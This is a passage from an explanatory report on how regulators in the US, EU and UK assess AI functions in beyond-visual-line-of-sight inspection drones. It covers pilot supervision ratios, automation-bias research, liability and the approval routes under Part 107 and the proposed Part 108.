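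Regulators have approved ratios well above five. Percepto, which makes inspection drones that fly from docking stations, has announced an FAA waiver that allows one pilot to operate up to 30 at once. By the basic formula, each drone could need no more than two minutes of attention per hour. That is plausible for routine flights around a fenced industrial site, but it doesn't mean one person could handle 30 copies of function B in shared airspace. Under SORA, an operator can include several simultaneous flights in one assessment. Under the Law Commission's approach, the CAA would decide the number of drones per pilot case by case, and it should ask for the time budget behind that number.

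### What experiments found

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, accounting for waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. More automation shortened the queue, but operators still had to notice when something was wrong.

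People tend to miss what a machine hasn't flagged, as a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed. In the experiment, 80 students did a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it, although both groups could see the same gauges.

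That result applies most directly to function A. A screen that shows no warning makes looking for a worn bearing seem unnecessary, even though the technician could still see it as easily as before. In the earlier motor example, the technician's miss rate had to rise from 10% to 50% before function A did more harm than good. The students' miss rate rose from 3% to 41%, so a rise of that size is plausible.

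Long quiet periods also lead to distraction. In a 2013 study, Cummings and colleagues had 30 people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with the system needing their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. But the second-best performer, who was distracted for nearly a third of the session, scored only 1% below the best, apparently by checking the screen at regular intervals.

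Regular checking may work well for a task that can wait a few minutes, but it doesn't protect against a danger that develops in 25 seconds. Someone who looks at the screen for ten seconds in every minute will be looking elsewhere when most helicopters appear, so the alert has to be loud enough to get their attention.

These are fairly old laboratory studies, and students with no licence to lose may behave differently from professional pilots. Newer displays may also help supervisors catch errors. An applicant can run its own trials to find out how well supervisors perform in a particular control room. As with function A's miss rate, showing with 95% confidence that supervisors catch at least 90% of errors takes 29 catches in a row. Each error should come without warning, late in a realistic shift. With one error in each four-hour session, the trials would take 116 simulator hours, far fewer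 than the 30,000 flight hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁴.

The applicant should record the slow responses as well as the average. If pilots take 11 seconds on average but 20 seconds in one encounter out of ten, they exceed the time budget in those slower encounters.

### Pilots, operators and aviation staff disagree

The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, insist in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that humans must retain full control and accountability in all operations. They also want training that preserves pilots' core skills.

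The European association, ECA, particularly objects to "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can understand or track. It told Halldale that they are unsuitable for safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. It also fears that an AI system might reach the edge of its operational domain and invent an answer without telling the user, as in the pond example.

Taken strictly, this would exclude function A as well as function B, since nobody can tell what a trained network has learned by reading its parameters. EASA responds by asking for different explanations for different people. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* distinguishes what the user needs during the flight from what engineers and accident investigators need afterwards. In the helicopter encounter, the pilot needs the traffic's position, the planned descent and the number of seconds left to object. A picture of which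 pixels influenced the network would only use up that time. This approach can make oversight workable, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks nobody should fly with software whose reasoning engineers can't trace.

By contrast, Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) that requiring human approval for every AI decision would defeat the purpose of automation and could create safety risks. Yi wants regulators and operators to define which decisions a system may make alone, which need confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency for people to review later. Operators of many drones have a commercial interest in this argument because approvals limit how many drones each pilot can handle.

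In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. The automatic collision-avoidance system on one had instructed its crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew also descended, as their own system instructed. A late human command can be worse than none, particularly if the human has an older picture of the traffic than the machine does. A remote pilot whose map lags by a second or two could make the same mistake.

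But the systems on those aircraft coordinated with each other and used rules that engineers could check. The accident is a good reason to stop a pilot and a proven avoidance function from giving the drone opposite commands, but it doesn't justify trusting a learned function that is still unproven.

The people who work in aviation are somewhere in between. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, surveyed 231 aviation professionals for EASA about eight imagined uses of AI. Averaged over comfort, trust and acceptance, they gave the uses 4.4 out of 7. Two-thirds rejected at least one. Some of the scores are surprising:

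| Imagined use | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Allocating airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
| Working in a team with AI | 4.71 |
| Starting a go-around (an abandoned landing) automatically | 4.46 |
| Assisting with maintenance | 4.36 |
| Monitoring a pilot's workload through body data | 4.18 |

Maintenance scored a tenth of a point lower than a system that takes control of an aircraft near the ground. The maintenance question involved letting AI decide whether an aircraft was fit to fly, which goes well beyond function A's prediction. Given that difference and the small gap, the scores don't show that respondents think diagnosis is riskier than control. They do suggest that professionals react to how much a tool takes over from them, whatever its label.

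The lowest-rated use was one in which AI replaced air traffic controllers, who would then lose their skills. Comfort with it averaged 3.62, and respondents were convinced that they couldn't recover the situation by hand if the technology failed. Skill loss is also a serious risk for remote pilots, whose main job may be to take over a few times a year. Regular simulator practice would help them keep their skills.

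The survey can't show how much oversight a drone needs, because none of the eight uses it covered involved drones. EASA also recruited respondents partly through its own AI community, and 76% worked directly with AI, so they probably know more about AI than most of their colleagues. They answered in January 2024, before many people had used the current generation of AI agents.

### Who answers for a decision

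People and companies must remain legally responsible when authority passes to function B, because the function can't pay damages, lose a licence or explain itself to an accident inquiry.

Under EU Regulation 2019/947, the drone operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight. If the flight is autonomous, the operator must instead ensure that the pilot's responsibilities and tasks are properly allocated for every phase. An operator therefore can't claim that nobody was in charge because the AI was flying. But the rule lets the operator decide who does what, and SORA doesn't cover liability.

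The manufacturer can be liable too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective drone can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. They still have to show that the drone was defective and caused the injury, which may be difficult if the only evidence is a neural network's choice of landing site. The directive therefore lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases.

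The remote pilot's position is the most delicate. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes EASA's draft as keeping the human predominantly responsible at Level 2B but giving the AI full authority at Level 3. EASA doesn't say who is responsible for decisions at Level 3, and its September 2026 paper lists this as a question for authorities to ask applicants.

Yi points out that someone can be formally responsible for an outcome yet have had no real chance to influence it, for lack of time, knowledge or tools. Comparing the time available with the time needed is a practical way to test whether a pilot had that chance. If the helicopter alert reached a pilot 12 seconds before the collision, and the descent alone took eight, the pilot had less than four seconds to do 11 seconds' work. Blaming the pilot would be unfair and would leave the design unchanged for the next flight.

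Asked who should be responsible when people work with AI, 34% of Berlenga's respondents chose the organisation that deploys the system and 13% chose the human user. For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%.

A fair allocation of responsibility would depend on what each party controls. The pilot is responsible for decisions that the pilot had the time and information to make. The operator is responsible for the number of drones per pilot, the training and the choice of route. The manufacturer is responsible for how function B behaves inside its declared operational domain. An authority that approves a supervision ratio without seeing a time budget is also partly to blame, though a court probably wouldn't hold it liable.

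Human oversight works only if investigators can reconstruct who had control. Yi suggests recording each important decision with the information the system received and the alternatives it considered, and treating every handover as a separate event with its own rules. For function B, the log should also show when the link dropped, when each alert reached the pilot's screen and when the pilot's command reached the drone. Investigators need all three times to tell whether a pilot was careless or had no chance to respond.

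## Getting approval in the United States

A company that wants to fly the inspection drone beyond visual line of sight in the US needs permission from the FAA. None of the ways to get it includes a separate approval for AI. The FAA looks at functions A and B only where they affect something it already regulates, such as how the drone avoids other aircraft or how the company maintains it.

Operators currently use waivers, exemptions and, for deliveries, air carrier certificates. Part 108, the general rule meant to replace much of this, missed its deadline of 7 December 2026. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Applicants therefore have only the August 2025 proposal to plan from, and the final rule may differ.

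### Waivers, exemptions and air carrier certificates

Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers drones under 55 lb (25 kg). It requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, but the FAA can waive that requirement if it finds that the operator can fly safely under the waiver's terms. The applicant describes the operation and, according to the GAO, explains in detail how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. Function B gets most of its scrutiny in this application. The FAA has approved cameras, microphones and radar, each for at least one operator, so a camera-based system has a precedent. But if function B also turns the drone by itself, the applicant has to explain what happens when it misses an aircraft or turns the drone for no reason.

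Part 107 also requires the remote pilot to be able to direct the drone, and to ensure that it poses no undue hazard after a loss of control "for any reason". Neither duty is on the list of rules the FAA can waive. The second duty gives the agency a reason to ask what function B does when the link fails, even though Part 107 doesn't mention AI.

Function A gets much less attention. The pilot must check before each flight that the drone is in a safe condition, but Part 107 sets no inspection schedule for motors. Unless the waiver itself relies on regular inspections, a company could replace them with function A's warnings without asking anyone. In the earlier assessment, that change raised function A's hazard grade by two steps.

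An exemption covers flights that a Part 107 waiver can't, for example because the drone weighs 55 lb or more. According to an FAA timeline, the agency granted the first drone exemptions in 2014 and issued exemptions for BVLOS flight in 2023. The applicant must show that the flight would be at least as safe as one under the ordinary rule, or that the exemption wouldn't reduce safety. The law behind most of these exemptions lists the drone's size, weight, speed and "operational capability", along with where and when it flies. Function B's authority would fit most naturally under operational capability.

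Companies that carry other people's goods for payment beyond visual line of sight need a Part 135 certificate, the kind that charter airlines hold. Seven drone operators have one. The FAA reviews the company's manuals, training and maintenance, and watches it demonstrate its procedures. The drone needs its own approval, through an exemption or a type certificate. The FAA has granted type certificates to some delivery drones largely because they completed long series of test flights without a serious failure. Those flights test the automation along with the motors and battery, but as a test of function B they have the usual limits of flight testing.

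The inspection drone carries no goods, so its operator would normally apply for a Part 107 waiver. The FAA says it has started using AI to process those applications faster.

### Permits, certificates and the manufacturer's declaration

Part 108 would cover flights at or below 400 ft (about 120 m) from launch sites that the operator designates in advance and controls access to. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists infrastructure inspection among the permitted uses and notes that drones still couldn't carry people.

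The operator would need either a permit or a certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A permit is for lower-risk work with limits on weight, fleet size and scope, and the FAA could issue it quickly. A certificate is for operations that carry more risk because of the drones' size, weight, speed or number. The FAA would review the operation thoroughly before granting a certificate. The company would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal way of finding and reducing hazards.

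With either authorisation, the operator would also need approval for the area, and would give the FAA its boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and the take-off and landing places. The operator would also have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have procedures for a lost link. For function B, it would have to state in these procedures whether the AI keeps choosing landing sites or hands over to a pre-programmed return.

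The drone wouldn't need a traditional airworthiness certificate, even if it weighed 1,320 lb (about 600 kg). Instead, the manufacturer would test it against industry standards that the FAA has accepted, and declare that it complies. Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line Of Sight Operations* (2025) calls such a standard a "means of compliance", an accepted way of showing that the drone satisfies a general requirement. In the EU, EASA would verify the inspection drone's design before it flew over the suburb. For the same flight, Part 108 would still rely on the manufacturer's declaration, but would add restrictions on how the drone is flown.

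Approval therefore depends heavily on the standards. The fact sheet lists none for learned software, and the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft. The ASTM standard on run-time monitors is already available, so a manufacturer could base its case on a conventional geofence that limits function B. The FAA would still have to accept the ASTM standard for this purpose.

Manufacturers would keep records of test data, each configuration and safety in service. Retraining function B would add to this work, because a new set of parameters is a new configuration for safety purposes. A manufacturer that treated it as a routine software update would be relying on a declaration about the earlier version of the controller.

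### Supervisors, coordinators and limits on manual control

Part 108 would replace the remote pilot with two jobs, neither of which would require a pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for staff training and for the safety and security of the whole operation. A flight coordinator would watch individual flights and intervene if necessary.

Readers of the proposal disagree about who would need a coordinator. The law firm Hogan Lovells says that every operator would need a supervisor but only some would need coordinators. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) says in its summary that every operator would need both. The FAA's fact sheet lists both jobs under certificated operators and does not mention permit holders. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that experts also found the proposal inconsistent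 in places about supervision. In some cases, one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones with only broad organisational control. A company that planned to run function B without a coordinator would need the final text to settle whether one is required.

The coordinator would also have limited control over the drone. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a commercial training school, attributes this to a requirement called simplified user interaction, which reduces the need for a human pilot. A coordinator might be able to order the drone to hover, return or land, but not steer it by hand.

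The FAA reasons that the industry already relies on technology for safety, partly because nobody on board can take control. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the agency as writing that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease".

Simple commands suit the helicopter encounter fairly well, because a single "descend" button could help the pilot choose a response faster. Having only simple commands is more of a problem during a landing. If function B picks a field with a child in it, the coordinator may be able to stop the descent but not fly the drone to the empty field next door.

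The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator may fly several drones at once, so it could ask how much attention each copy of function B needs.

### Traffic services under Part 146

A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate automated data service providers. These companies could help keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft, for example by comparing planned routes before take-off. The FAA would approve each provider and require its services to meet industry standards. An operator could also be its own provider.

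Traffic service providers would face more explicit software rules than the FAA's summary gives for the drone's own AI. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments* describes duties on cybersecurity, quality management, software versions and notice of updates. The FAA could therefore examine software differently depending on where it runs. Function B's route planner falls under the manufacturer's declaration if it runs on the drone, but Part 146 could apply if another company offers it as a traffic service. Landing-site selection would normally stay on board, because the drone needs it when the link is down.

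The table shows where each function would come up.

| Part of the approval | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 waiver | Usually only through the check before each flight | Detect and avoid, and the response to a lost link |
| Part 135 certificate | The maintenance programme | The drone's own approval, the manuals and the staff training |
| Part 108 declaration | Only if the design relies on it, for example to detect faults in flight | Tests against accepted standards |
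| Part 108 area approval | Normally not at all | Lost-link procedures and restrictions over populated areas |
| Part 108 records and reports | Mechanical problems and inspections | Unplanned landings, lost links and flights into unauthorised areas |
| Part 146 | Not at all | Only services that keep aircraft apart |

The reporting duties would be particularly useful for function B. Operators would have to tell the FAA about unplanned and precautionary landings and any loss of communication, so the agency would learn of many of the times when function B acted alone.

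Another new rule could affect function A sooner. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines*, reports that from 11 January 2027 drones may follow inspection programmes developed by their manufacturer or owner. An owner covered by that rule could propose using function A's warnings to decide when to open a motor. If the FAA reviewed that programme, it would examine the decision that determines function A's hazard grade.

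### Does automation change the rating?

The FAA's proposed Part 108 sorts operations mainly by the drone's weight and speed, the size of the fleet and the number of people below. It has no equivalent of EASA's AI levels. It defines five population categories, and the restrictions increase with population density. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) says the FAA would measure density with LandScan USA, a population data set from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

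Suppose the inspection company holds a permit for a few drones that fly pre-programmed routes over farmland. It could then make any of these changes:

| Change | Likely effect under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Uses function A in the workshop | No change to the permit |
| Adds function B to the drones | Still a permit, but the manufacturer has to show that the changed design meets the standards |
| Buys enough drones to pass the permit's fleet limit | A certificate, with a safety management system and more oversight |
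| Moves the flights to a suburb | A higher population category, with more restrictions |
| Asks one person to oversee ten drones | Case-by-case review |

Under the proposed Part 108, the type of authorisation an operator needs can depend on how many drones it has, but not on whether they control their own routes. The claim that Part 108 accepts highly automated flight without a separate tier for AI is therefore largely correct. The proposal even limits manual control.

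The proposal's requirements still depend partly on the degree of automation, according to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*. The standards for the drone, the rules on staff and the review of multi-drone flights all depend on what the automation can do. Unlike the EU's system, the proposal has no single grade for automation that would let a developer know in advance how much evidence a learned function needs.

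Weight is a reasonable guide to the harm a drone can do on the ground. A 600 kg drone falling from 60 m would hit with about 60 times the energy of the 10 kg inspection drone falling from the same height. Weight is a much poorer guide to harm in the air, because even a 10 kg drone can bring down a helicopter. Function B's worst failure, a turn towards other traffic, is catastrophic however small the fleet is. Regulators therefore have a good reason to examine that function separately, which Part 108 leaves to the technical standards.

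### The AI roadmap and the automation framework

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, a year before it proposed Part 108. The roadmap describes how the agency plans to develop ways of assuring that AI is safe, but places no requirements on applicants. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing aviation methods and industry standards. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it.

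The FAA's roadmap also distinguishes learned AI, in which the model is frozen, from learning AI, in which the model keeps changing in service. Functions A and B are both learned AI, even if their developer retrains them every year.

This distinction doesn't separate function A from function B. The FAA's 2025 automation framework comes closer because it treats information automation and control automation differently. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) uses a "safety continuum", in which the agency's oversight increases with risk to the public. Part 108 applies that principle to whole operations. An applicant with function B would benefit if the FAA also applied it to individual tasks and published the evidence it expects for each.

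### Right of way and aircraft that don't broadcast

Pilots of crewed aircraft object most strongly to the proposed right-of-way rules. Drones flown under Part 107 must give way to every other aircraft. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the consultation, says that Part 108 drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would give way to an aircraft that is broadcasting its position or is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and to any aircraft it encounters in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas (Category 5). More than half of the approximately 3,100 comments discussed this proposal.

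A crop duster flying over farmland without a transmitter would have to avoid the inspection drone. The FAA's guidance to pilots allows about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. If the two aircraft approach each other at a combined 80 m/s, the crop duster's pilot has to spot the drone from 1 km away. At that distance, a drone 2 m across looks as wide as a 2 mm bead held a metre from the eye. The agricultural pilots' association (NAAA) says in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

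The drone might not detect the crop duster either. The proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, function B could comply by relying on broadcasts alone, and would then never react to an aircraft that doesn't broadcast.

AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants to keep right-of-way rules that depend on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants every BVLOS drone to detect and avoid other aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position, as Ryan reports. Other commenters reply that the equipment is too expensive and that nobody has adequately proved that it improves safety. Many prefer cheap, portable transmitters for crewed aircraft. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B transmitters below 500 ft but decided against proposing this because of the cost.

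AOPA has the stronger argument for flights over open farmland, because the proposal relies on pilots to avoid drones they may be unable to see. But AOPA's solution would probably put more AI into drones. A camera or microphone needs software to tell a distant aeroplane from a bird or a tractor, and developers often train that software on examples. The FAA would then need good evidence about more learned functions while the standards for them are unfinished. Portable transmitters would avoid part of that problem, but a drone that relies on them won't detect an aircraft whose transmitter has failed, for example because of a flat battery.

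### Operators' objections to the automation rules

Some operators fear that Part 108 would end flights that the FAA already allows. The drone software company Aloft told the agency that most BVLOS flights combine automation with human control, and that thousands of waivers have shown the combination to be safe. Aloft wants the rule to recognise visual observers and pilot intervention as safety measures. If the final rule requires simplified controls, a company whose pilots now steer by hand around towers might have to buy different drones.

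The FAA can reply that manual control adds little when delay and reaction time take up most of the warning time. That is convincing for an encounter with a helicopter, but less so for a slow inspection beside a tower, where a skilled pilot may have a minute to choose the next move. The safety record under the waivers doesn't establish how much manual control adds, because each waiver came with its own restrictions. A transition period would at least let operators keep flying while they adapt. According to Ryan, the drone industry association AUVSI has asked for provisions that move waiver holders into the new system.

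Part 108 might tolerate weak automation. It reduces the human role and drops the requirement for a pilot's certificate, but the FAA's summary sets no minimum performance for the software that takes over. A drone that only follows a fixed route and lands when the link fails could meet a rule about automation even if it can't recognise a road below.

Accepted standards can set the minimum for a geofence or a fixed return, because engineers know how to specify and test them. The standard needed for function B doesn't yet exist in final form. Until it does, the FAA could accept declarations about learned controllers only where a run-time monitor limits their authority, and ask for direct evidence in other cases. Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* reports that industry officials also expect more work after the rule appears.

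### The US, EU and UK compared

In the table, function A predicts motor faults while regular inspections continue, and function B reroutes the drone by itself while a person supervises.

| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the flight | FAA waiver now; a Part 108 permit or certificate if the rule takes effect | National authority, using SORA | CAA, using UK SORA |
| Main basis of the rating | The applicant's safety explanation now; weight, speed, fleet size and population under Part 108 | Ground and air risk, which set the SAIL | Ground and air risk, which set the SAIL |
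| Scale for AI or automation | Non-binding framework that rates each task | EASA AI levels 0 to 3B | JARUS automation levels 0 to 5 |
| Function A | Part of maintenance; no separate AI approval | Level 1A; may need no qualification if technicians fully and independently verify its output | Part of the maintenance evidence |
| Function B | Detect and avoid and lost-link procedures now; a manufacturer's declaration under Part 108 | Level 2B; EASA verifies the drone's design from SAIL IV | Part of the evidence for the operation; the CAA oversees the system that contains the AI |
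| AI rules still to come | The standards that Part 108 would rely on | Aviation rules that take the AI Act into account | Initial CAA guidance, due early in 2027 |
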